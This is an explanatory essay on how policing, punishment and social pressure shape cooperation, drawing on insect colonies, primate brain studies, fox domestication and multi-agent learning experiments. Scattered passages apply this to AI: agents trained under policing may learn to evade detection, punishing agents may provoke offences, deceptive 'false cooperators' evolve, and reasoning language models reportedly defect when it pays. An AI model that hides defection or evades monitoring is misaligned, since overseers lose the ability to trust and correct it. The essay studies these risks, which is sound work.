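Honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens, because only a larva fed royal jelly in a special large cell can develop into one. About 0.01% of females become queens, whereas the theory predicts 56% if larvae could choose for themselves. *Melipona* workers lack this control because queens are no bigger than workers and grow in the same kind of closed cell. Up to 20% of *Melipona* females become queens, as the theory predicts, and the workers kill the surplus.

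### Policing across ten species

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested the theory on nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured how effective policing was by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones, and dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries. Five of the species show the range of results.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with queen | Workers laying, without queen |
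|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honeybee** | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| **Common wasp** | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| **European hornet** | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| **Saxon wasp** | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| **Asian paper wasp** | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). In colonies with a queen, workers laid eggs more often in species where they were more closely related (0.82), the reverse of what kinship alone would predict. In queenless colonies, they laid less often where they were more closely related (−0.79). Kinship therefore does restrain workers, but in colonies with a queen its effect is masked by policing, which tends to be strongest where workers are least related.

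Ten species is a small sample, and lack of policing is not the only difference in a queenless colony, which is also about to die out and has less need of workers. The figures also suggest that policing has to be nearly certain to deter workers from laying eggs. In Saxon wasps, and in a related species where policing was 94.1% effective, workers were about as likely to lay eggs in colonies with a queen as in colonies without one.

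Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that the usual explanation, based on relatedness, neglects efficiency. Workers that lay eggs do less work for the colony, so policing could benefit the colony whatever the relatedness. European hornets fit this argument. Their queens usually mate once, which makes workers more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet the workers still police. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that policing has other benefits, but cite a later comparison of 90 species. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species where they were more closely related to each other's.

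### When policing spreads

A model that Steven Frank published in 1995 leaves out the details of bees and asks when any group should evolve policing. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a fuller version. In the simplest form, each individual has a level of selfishness *z* between 0 and 1, the group's average is *g*, and the individual's success is

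*w* = (*z*/*g*) × (1 − *g*).

For herders on a shared pasture, *z*/*g* is one herder's share of the grass, and it increases if that herder is greedier than the rest. The second factor is the total amount of grass, which shrinks as the group gets greedier.

Suppose an individual becomes slightly more selfish. Its relatives in the group tend to carry the same genes, so if its own selfishness rises by a small amount *d*, the group's average rises by *rd*, where *r* is its relatedness to the group. Its share grows by a fraction *d*/*z* because of its own greed, but shrinks by *rd*/*g* because its neighbours are greedier too. The total shrinks by a fraction *rd*/(1 − *g*). Selfishness stops changing when the gain equals the losses, and by then everyone has the same level, so *g* = *z*:

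1/*z* = *r*/*z* + *r*/(1 − *z*), which gives *z* = 1 − *r*.

Clones evolve no selfishness. In a large group of strangers, *r* is close to 0, selfishness rises almost to 1, and the group destroys nearly everything it could have shared. In between, each individual's success equals *r*, so members related by 1/4 get a quarter of what they would get if everyone were completely restrained.

Frank then lets individuals spend effort on policing, at a cost of *c* per unit, as a fraction of their own success. Policing makes the division of resources fairer and prevents some of the damage from selfishness. Fairer division makes no difference at first, because everyone is equally selfish and already gets an equal share, so the benefit has to come from preventing damage. If an individual starts to police by a small amount *d*, the group's average effort rises by *rd*. That raises the total by a fraction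 *rd* × *g*/(1 − *g*). Since *g* is 1 − *r*, this simplifies to (1 − *r*)*d*, and policing spreads if

1 − *r* > *c*.

If *c* is 0.16, for example, policing spreads in any group with relatedness below 0.84. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing would prevent little damage.

The prediction for strangers depends on the questionable assumption that policing takes a fraction of an individual's success. In a group where selfishness has left everyone with almost nothing, that fraction amounts to almost nothing too. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, changed this assumption and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. A simple variant shows why. If policing instead takes a fixed amount *c*, it spreads only when relatedness *r* satisfies *r*(1 − *r*) > *c*. With *c* at 0.16, relatedness must be between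 0.2 and 0.8; below 0.2, most of the benefit goes to strangers.

El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing never becomes complete if it can't fully repair the harm done by selfishness, and that it is harder to evolve in large groups. Policing is easier to maintain than to start from nothing. A developer who wants a population to police itself may therefore do better to include some agents that already punish cheats than to wait for them to appear.

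### How far enforcement explains cooperation

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, claim that enforcement is often critical to cooperation at every scale of life. Some enforcement doesn't require any individual to police the others. For example, when an animal makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome in a pair normally has an equal chance of being passed on. Because a chromosome can't gain at its partner's expense, it gains only if the whole animal does well.

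Enforcement also works between species, where kinship can't help. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but sometimes bite the client instead. Clients chase cleaners that bite them, and those cleaners then cheat less. Clients also avoid cleaners they have seen cheating others. Soybean plants cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria don't supply nitrogen. These partnerships resemble the relationship between people and AI systems more than a beehive does, because the partners are unrelated and one can withdraw something the other needs.

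The claim that enforcement is central to cooperation is stronger for maintaining cooperation than for starting it. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think high relatedness was probably necessary for insect workers to evolve. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that coercion began the process, since elaborate policing makes sense only in a society that already exists. Ågren and colleagues also define enforcement broadly. Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted that enforcement is central but objected to the definition, and Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected their objection.

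### Who pays for punishment

Eating an egg undoes a selfish act without hurting the bee that laid it. Punishment, by contrast, harms the offender in the hope of better behaviour later. The punisher usually loses something now, while everyone shares the later benefit.

Suppose one member of a group of ten never contributes. Another member can give up 2 points to punish the non-contributor, who then makes contributions worth 0.5 points to each of the other nine. Together the nine gain 4.5 points, but a lone punisher ends up 1.5 points worse off. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It also arises among the users of a fishery when each leaves the punishing to the others.

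One solution is to act together. If all nine share the loss, each gives up about 0.22 points and gains 0.5. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) points out that people often do gang up on free-riders when this is worthwhile, whereas earlier models had individuals punish without coordinating. Another solution is for the strongest to do most of the policing. In one of Frank's models, individuals with slightly more resources take on this role because they lose relatively less by it. In a mixed population of AI agents, those with the most computing power might do the same, and the others would then depend on them to behave well.

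A group that solves this problem can enforce any rule, including a harmful one. If an agent loses 2 points by obeying a rule and 3 points in punishment for breaking it, it does better to obey, whether the rule protects a fishery or ruins it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". Members may even punish cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment. One motive is competition, since an agent may look like a better partner if it damages a rival's standing.

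### Poisonous berries and silly rules

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether artificial agents could learn to enforce a rule. Eight learning agents at a time were placed in a grid world with berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act, after which every berry the agent ate was worth only 1 point. With no rules, populations never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because the delay hid the link between eating them and losing points later.

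In another version, eating a poisonous berry marked an agent with a new colour that the others could see. Any agent could fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The agents first stopped shooting unmarked neighbours, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because they had no reason to comply until enforcement worked.

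The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, a "silly rule". Agents with two forbidden berries eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. They had more chances to practise punishing, and once they had learned to punish accurately they kept doing so, whereas some populations with only the useful rule went back to shooting at random. However, the silly rule raised the group's total score only in the middle of training, because agents also lost points by enforcing it.

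The experiment is better evidence about how agents learn to enforce a rule than about how they learn to cooperate. Berries were plentiful, and an agent that ate poison harmed only itself, so there was no social dilemma to solve. The environment also supplied the rule, the mark and the reward for punishing.

### Punishment in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained five agents on repeated prisoner's dilemmas over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Agents could punish cooperators as well as defectors. In direct punishment, an agent could punish its own partner. In third-party punishment, agents who had not been in the game could punish those who had. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. In some versions, agents could also choose partners by reputation, which rose when an agent punished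 a defector and fell when it punished a cooperator.

The researchers compared two bonuses for punishing a defector. With a bonus of 7 points, the punisher lost 3 overall, and with a bonus of 12 it gained 2. All populations came to cooperate with the larger bonus. None learned to punish or cooperate with the smaller one, even when agents could earn a good reputation by punishing and choose partners by reputation.

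With direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors increased their rewards, and cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, and sooner, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated most but had the lowest rewards. This can happen because punishing a defector reduces the combined reward of the two agents involved by only 1 point, whereas punishing a cooperator reduces it by 13, and using both kinds doubled the opportunities to punish cooperators. Populations with direct punishment and partner choice had the highest rewards, despite somewhat less cooperation.

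### Paying for unrewarding jobs

Sanctions can also be rewards. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied groups that need members to do jobs that bring them no reward. In one game, agents on a grid choose to be foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Hunters get more reward than foragers, but only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaners and soldiers get none, although without them waste builds up and raiders steal the food. Selfish learners all became foragers.

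The researchers gave each group a norm, which was a table stating how much an agent in one role should give to, or take from, a neighbour in another. A program made random changes to the table and kept those that raised the group's average score, with a penalty for complicated tables. Under one resulting norm, in a world with both waste and raiders, hunters took 2.28 points from foragers and gave 0.57 to cleaners and 0.42 to soldiers. Selfish agents under such norms filled all the necessary roles. They also did better than agents trained to maximise their neighbours' rewards, which supports the view that incentives can matter more than good intentions.

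The search didn't always succeed. In a second game, about a shared pasture, selfish herders quickly exhausted the grass. In two of the game's five settings, the search found a norm that prevented this in only 4 and 7 of 30 runs, respectively. Agents also couldn't refuse to apply the sanctions. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming that the group has another norm requiring members to take part, so their model assumes the second-order problem is already solved. Selection also acted on the group's score, so the experiment is closer to Muir's breeding of whole cages of hens than to agents learning norms from each other.

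### Whether the agents invented policing

Other researchers left more of the norm for agents to discover. In 2021 Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that could see every sanction in their group and used them to learn which behaviour the group disapproved of. Groups of these agents developed their own norms, but the designers had given each agent a motive to punish the same behaviour as the rest of its group. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) added milder forms of pressure. In its simulated pandemic, a healthy agent could force an infected one into quarantine, warn it about the penalty or just hint at disapproval. Societies that used hints settled on norms faster and needed fewer penalties. Here too, the researchers supplied the rule that infected agents should stay out of public places and rewarded agents for following it, and all the messages were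 honest.

None of these populations invented policing from nothing, but some learned whom to punish and when, a real achievement for small networks that started with random behaviour. The motive to punish is harder to learn, since Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents never learned to punish when doing so reduced their own reward.

It may be unfair to expect agents to invent everything, since evolution also built on existing behaviour. Biologists have seen a solitary digger wasp eat an egg that an intruder had laid, so egg-eating can exist without a society. Relatedness then gave honeybee workers a reason to eat each other's eggs. But if a developer replaces relatedness with a reward for punishing, the punisher benefits from other agents' offences. For Köster's agents, hitting one marked neighbour was worth almost four berries. Agents rewarded this way might learn to provoke offences, or to leave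 some offenders unreformed.

Language models are trained on text that describes punishment, so they don't need thousands of episodes to learn what it is for. Researchers can also have an outside institution monitor and penalise the agents, as Pierucci and colleagues did in 2026. That avoids the second-order problem inside the group, but it doesn't test whether a group can police itself.

Policing during training could also teach agents to avoid detection. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species enter queenless colonies and lay eggs there, where no policing takes place. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who would have eaten their eggs. Even when agents don't try to evade policing, their cooperation may depend on it, as it does among honeybee workers. Developers who train agents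 under policing would therefore need to remove the punishers afterwards, without telling the agents, and count how many still cooperate.

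## Whether social life selects for cooperation or for cunning

A Cape honeybee that evades policing probably does so through the smell of her eggs. Animals with larger brains can remember who cheated them, notice who is watching and guess what others want. Many biologists think these animals became intelligent because they had to deal with each other. If that is right, agents that learn in populations should get better at understanding other agents, but they might use this understanding to help or exploit them.

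### Other minds as the hard problem

Apes solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories, but the wild gorillas that the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use tools, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying. In *The social function of intellect* (1976), Humphrey proposed that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes. Each member of a group gains by keeping the group together, but also by outmanoeuvring other members. As in chess, every move changes what the other player will do next, so an ape can't rely on past experience alone.

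Humphrey also described an evolutionary "ratchet". An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if clever animals have more young, the next generation faces cleverer rivals. Humphrey thought the ratchet would stop when social arguments took too much time away from finding food. Leibo and colleagues' autocurriculum is a similar ratchet among learning agents.

Later researchers developed the two sides of his idea separately. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten studied the competitive side, which they called Machiavellian intelligence. They collected reports of tactical deception, in which an animal gains by using an ordinary action in a way that others will misread. For example, a young baboon might escape a chase by staring at the horizon as if it had seen a predator.

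Michael Tomasello developed the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that social life selects for cooperation. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* (Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2026) gives a version in which early humans began about 2 million years ago to hunt or scavenge large animals that nobody could secure alone. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Suppose two people who hunt together get 3 points each, a person who hunts alone gets 0, and a person who gathers small food gets 1 whatever anyone else does. Each does best to join the hunt if the other does, so selection favours people who are good at agreeing on a goal and holding each other to it.

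Depending on partners also gives people a reason to look after them. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* compares this to kin selection. If an individual gets back a share *s* of its partner's gain *B*, helping leaves it better off when *sB* is greater than *C*, the amount it gives up to help. This is Hamilton's rule with dependence in place of relatedness. Some evidence comes from three-year-olds, who were more likely to share rewards equally when they had needed their partner's help to get them. Li and colleagues think that larger groups began competing with each other around 130,000 years ago, and that people then extended this concern to group members they had never met.

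The first step explains coordination better than sacrifice, because a stag hunt isn't a social dilemma. Someone who can eat without hunting still gains by staying home. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* also disputes the contrast that Tomasello and Henrike Moll drew between competitive apes and cooperative humans. Monkeys and apes live in groups partly to protect each other from predators, so they needed to cooperate long before humans existed.

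### Brain size, group size and fruit

Humphrey predicted that species with more complex societies would be more intelligent. In 1992 Robin Dunbar tested a version of this prediction on 38 genera of primates. He compared average group size with the neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (a region involved in learning and memory) divided by that of the rest of the brain. Primates in larger groups had higher ratios, while the share of fruit in their diet made no clear difference to the ratio.

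DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They used more than 140 species, whereas most older studies had fewer than 50, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Food for thought recipe for bigger brains*. After they adjusted for body size and shared ancestry, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. In the essay *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien recalls finding two earlier studies that both claimed to support the social hypothesis but contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where several males and females live together.

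In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues used a model in which brains take time to adapt to a new way of life. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size didn't explain. Brains tended to grow when species moved to more complex social systems and to shrink when they took up eating leaves. Group size had a slightly negative effect. Grabowski and colleagues suspect that leaf-eaters have smaller brains because a large digestive system leaves less energy for the brain. In that case, diet would limit brain size, and handling social life could still be one of the brain's functions.

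The social hypothesis is still plausible after these studies, but weaker than it looked in the 1990s. The studies also can't show whether social life selects for cooperation or for cunning, because an animal in a complex society has both more partners to work with and more rivals to deceive.

### The same tests for children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis by measuring particular skills instead of brain size. The hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from their group, and that these skills make the rest of human knowledge possible. It predicts that small children should beat apes on social tests before they beat them on physical ones. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should be ahead on both.

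The researchers gave 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks involved learning from others, communicating and understanding what others see or intend.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
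| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Recognising what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The pattern fits the cultural hypothesis well, but much of the social gap comes from one task. The social score averages three scales, one of which consists only of copying a demonstration. Without that scale, the gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Children also did better than apes on physical tasks where they had to infer a hidden cause, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be distinctive in understanding unseen causes generally, of which other people's thoughts are one kind.

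*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that studies like this one test apes in cages and children outside them, and that the two groups also differ in age and preparation. If the cages had lowered the apes' performance in general, their scores on the physical tasks should have suffered too, but the chimpanzees matched the children on those. However, the experimenters were human, which could easily matter more in tasks that involve learning from the experimenter. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these tasks found no sign that apes did better with their own species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely similar to the apes' on the same tests. The tests may therefore be too coarse to detect some real differences between species.

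Another comparison is between two species of ape, rather than between people and apes. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested both in zoos, where they live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This suggests that chances to learn from others can favour intelligence in general, although it is only one comparison between two species.

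None of these tasks required the child or ape to give anything up. Recognising someone's goal is useful for helping them or for reaching it first.

### Networks that evolved a memory

Simulations can show in which social situations the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved small neural networks that played either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snow, and each would prefer that the other dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

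Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten computing nodes between input and output, and each of these could have a memory node that stored its previous state. A network with no computing nodes always repeated its first move. In each generation, 50 networks all played each other. Their fitness was their average payoff minus a penalty for every node, and fitter networks left more offspring, with random mutations. The researchers ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations.

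In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 5. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. To see when memory is useful in a simplified case, suppose a population contains only tit-for-tat players and players who always defect. In long games, ignoring the first round and the penalty for nodes, a player would score as follows.

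| Share of tit-for-tat players | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Half** | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| **All** | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat needs memory, unlike simple defection and simple cooperation. If everyone defects, a simple defector scores as well as tit-for-tat and avoids the penalty for the extra nodes, and the same is true of a simple cooperator if everyone cooperates. Memory therefore improves an agent's net score only when the agent meets both kinds of partner and can treat them differently.

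The simulation gave a similar result. McNally and colleagues measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes, much like the first term of the Price equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this selection was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level. Networks evolved strategies resembling tit-for-tat, often with enough memory to forgive one defection but not two. Once most networks cooperated, simple cooperators spread because their smaller networks carried a smaller fitness penalty, and then defectors spread by exploiting them.

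Some networks became "false cooperators", which cooperated at first, then defected, and often cooperated again after many defections. Disguising defection was useful because partners could recognise defectors. More intelligent populations reached higher peaks of cooperation, but their average level in the prisoner's dilemma was lower (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, intelligence made almost no difference to the average.

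The networks had no kin, couldn't choose partners and played only one game, so the figures are a poor guide to how much language models would cooperate. McNally and colleagues suggest that close relatedness may even limit intelligence, because relatives can do well by cooperating unconditionally. If that applies to AI, a team of copies rewarded for its total score might learn to cooperate without learning much about other agents.

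### Why cooperation attracts deceivers

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, worked out when deceivers can spread. Their model contains conditional cooperators, open defectors, and deceivers, who defect but try to hide it. Suppose a player gains 1.5 points by receiving help and loses 0.5 by giving it, so two conditional cooperators each earn 1 point per round. Suppose also that they mistakenly help open defectors 20% of the time, so a defector earns 0.3 on average. A deceiver who fools them in 80% of rounds, and is helped by mistake in 20% of the rest, gets help in 84% of rounds and earns 1.26 before any loss from hiding. Deceivers therefore spread if hiding reduces their score by less than 0.26 points. If they fool their partners only half the time, they earn at most 0.9 and can't spread.

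If deceivers take over a population, they have nobody left to fool, and open defectors replace them because they spend no effort hiding their defection. But if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes common, cooperators and deceivers can coexist indefinitely.

McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species. They gave each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. More cooperative species had more reports of tactical deception, even after the researchers allowed for neocortex ratio and how much scientists had studied each species. Most of the reports are anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call the result initial support, not an authoritative test.

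Thinking can also undermine cooperation without any deception. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) describes a model in which the cooperators that evolve are cooperative by habit, and deliberate only to notice when defecting would benefit them more. Researchers have reported something similar in language models that reason at length.

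### Foxes bred for tameness

In all these accounts, animals shape each other, but people have also shaped animals directly. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. The experimenters tested how foxes reacted to a gloved hand and bred from roughly the tamest 10% of each generation. Most of the original foxes were fearful or aggressive, but *Human Social Evolution* reports that within several generations the population willingly approached people. The foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, and *Being a Dog* adds that they had much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

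The breeder needed many foxes to choose from, but scored each one only on how it responded to a person. A fox couldn't score higher by making another fox look worse, as a plant can by crowding its neighbours. A developer who rates a model's answers similarly chooses among many answers from one model. The foxes are therefore a good precedent for producing a friendly disposition through outside selection, without rivalry or cooperation among the learners.

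Critics dispute how much the experiment achieved. The foxes came from a farm population already bred in captivity for about 50 years. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises the objections of Lord and colleagues, who point out that the founders already had some of the physical traits that later became famous. They add that the experimenters started with a few unusually friendly foxes, so chance features of those animals could have spread through the line. Melinda Zeder replied that signs of domestication in farmed foxes are hardly evidence that domestication has no typical signs. *The taming of the neural crest* notes that most domesticated mammals have only some of the expected physical traits.

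The argument is mainly about ears and tails, which matter little here. The animals' farm background matters more, because it means the experiment didn't turn wild animals into tame ones within a few generations. It also makes the comparison with AI closer in one respect, since developers also start with something people have already influenced, a model that has learned from human writing.

A more serious limit is that tameness isn't cooperation. A fox that approaches a hand gives nothing up, and the test didn't measure how foxes treated each other. Living with people may select for social skill as well as calmness, since Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. However, *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that socialised wolves, and dolphins and seals with long experience of people, can also use human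 signals well. An individual can therefore learn some of these skills without domesticated ancestors.

### Whether humans tamed themselves

According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans became less aggressive much as the foxes did, but without an outside breeder. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has defended one version, in which people banded together to kill violent bullies, so calmer people left more descendants. Such policing would have changed the disposition of the species over many generations.

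If the hypothesis is right, human populations selected for cooperation without a breeder, which supports training agents in groups. But the group would have had to agree on what to punish, and the same process could have removed people who challenged a bad rule.

*Human Social Evolution* considers the alternative that people feel as much anger as their ancestors did but have more self-control. Herrmann and colleagues did find that children held back impulses better than apes, but this went with higher scores on the physical tasks, not the social ones. The distinction matters for AI because a self-controlled agent can still want to attack and wait until nobody is watching, whereas a tame agent has less wish to attack in the first place.

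### What an agent does with a good prediction

If population training enabled a selfish agent to predict its partner's next move perfectly, the agent's best response in a single round would depend on the game. The table uses the stag hunt described earlier and McNally and colleagues' payoffs for the other two games. In the stag hunt, "defect" means gathering food alone.

| Game | If the partner will cooperate | If the partner will defect |
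|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | Cooperate (3 instead of 1) | Defect (1 instead of 0) |
| **Snowdrift** | Defect (8 instead of 5) | Cooperate (2 instead of 1) |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Defect (7 instead of 6) | Defect (2 instead of 1) |

The same skill therefore leads the agent to cooperate with a willing partner in the stag hunt but exploit one in the snowdrift game. It does not change the agent's choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

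Concern for the partner changes the last row. Humphrey thought that social animals, unlike chess players, have sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals partly their own. With these payoffs, an agent that values its partner's points at more than a fifth of its own does better by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever it predicts its partner will do.

Studies of children also suggest that how well people understand others doesn't determine what they use that understanding for. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 young children three times over about eight months. Those who better understood that people want and know different things went on to lie more, although understanding that people can hold false beliefs didn't predict this. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang,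 Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that among 109 preschoolers, those who better understood false beliefs were more likely to tell lies that helped someone else.

Social pressure can plausibly teach an agent to model other agents, but whether it then helps or exploits them depends on the payoffs and on its concern for others. A developer who trains agents in a population should first measure how well each agent predicts its partners and then, separately, whether it cheats when those predictions let it do so safely.

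## When small agents learn to cooperate with each other

Researchers can test the population claim more cleanly with small neural networks that start with random behaviour than with animals or language models. These networks have no relatives, no culture and no human writing to imitate, so if they learn to cooperate, the cause must be the game, the rewards or their partners. Researchers have run such tests since the 1990s. Learners left to play each other have usually ended up defecting, and where they haven't, the researchers had added something to the setup.

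### Why independent learners defect

In 1996 Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had simple learning programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A learner facing a fixed tit-for-tat partner learned to cooperate, but cooperation was much harder to learn when two learners faced each other. In 2017 Joel Leibo and other researchers at DeepMind studied the problem in a grid world, where two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. The agents fired more when apples were scarce. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues showed that two randomly initialised learners usually ended in mutual defection even when they could calculate their expected scores exactly, so noisy experience was not the cause.

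Researchers call such learners naive, because each one treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. Suppose your partner cooperates with probability *p* after you cooperate and *q* after you defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating earns you 3*p* points per round in a long game, and always defecting earns 1 + 4*q*. Cooperating therefore earns more against tit-for-tat, where *p* is 1 and *q* is 0 (3 points to 1), but less against a partner who cooperates half the time whatever you do (1.5 points to 3). If *p* and *q* are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, always cooperating beats always defecting against only one partner in six.

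A naive learner with a random partner therefore usually starts by learning to defect. Its partner does the same for the same reason, and once both mostly defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA, was the first method designed to shape how another agent learns. A naive learner adjusts its own settings, θ₁, to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected score given its partner's current settings, θ₂. A LOLA learner instead raises

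*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step the partner is about to take to improve its own score. That step depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the LOLA learner treats it.

Suppose an agent cooperates half the time whatever its partner does, so the partner is about to learn to defect. If the agent starts cooperating 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 10% of the time after its partner defects, the partner can earn 2.7 points per round by cooperating and only 1.4 by defecting. The partner will then start learning to cooperate, which benefits the agent. A LOLA learner includes this benefit in its calculation, but a naive learner doesn't.

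Two LOLA learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. Each was trained only to maximise its own score, with no added reward for cooperating. Foerster and colleagues also found that either of two naive learners would have an incentive to switch to LOLA, because switching would raise its own score.

However, LOLA needs to know the partner's payoffs and learning rule, and must either know the partner's settings or estimate them from its behaviour. It also assumes the partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, since each agent expects to steer the other without adapting in return. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) gives an example from the hawk-dove game, where two agents can share food or fight over it.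 A LOLA agent that learned against itself chose to fight 70% of the time, which left both sides worse off than naive learning did.

### How an extortioner profits from a learner

An agent can also use its influence over a learner to exploit it. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies well suited to this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts that a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores. An extortionate strategy uses this relationship to claim the larger share. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* defines a strategy's extortion factor as the number of points the extortioner gains whenever its partner gains one.

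One of Press and Dyson's example strategies has a factor of 3. The table shows its chance of cooperating after each outcome, along with each player's score from that outcome minus 1, the score for mutual defection. In the "change" column, cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, so going from cooperating to an 11/13 chance of cooperating is a change of −2/13, or −4/26.

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next | Change | Extortioner's points above 1 | Partner's points above 1 |
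|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change equals the extortioner's gain above 1 minus three times the partner's, all divided by 26. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. The extortioner's average gain above 1 is therefore three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

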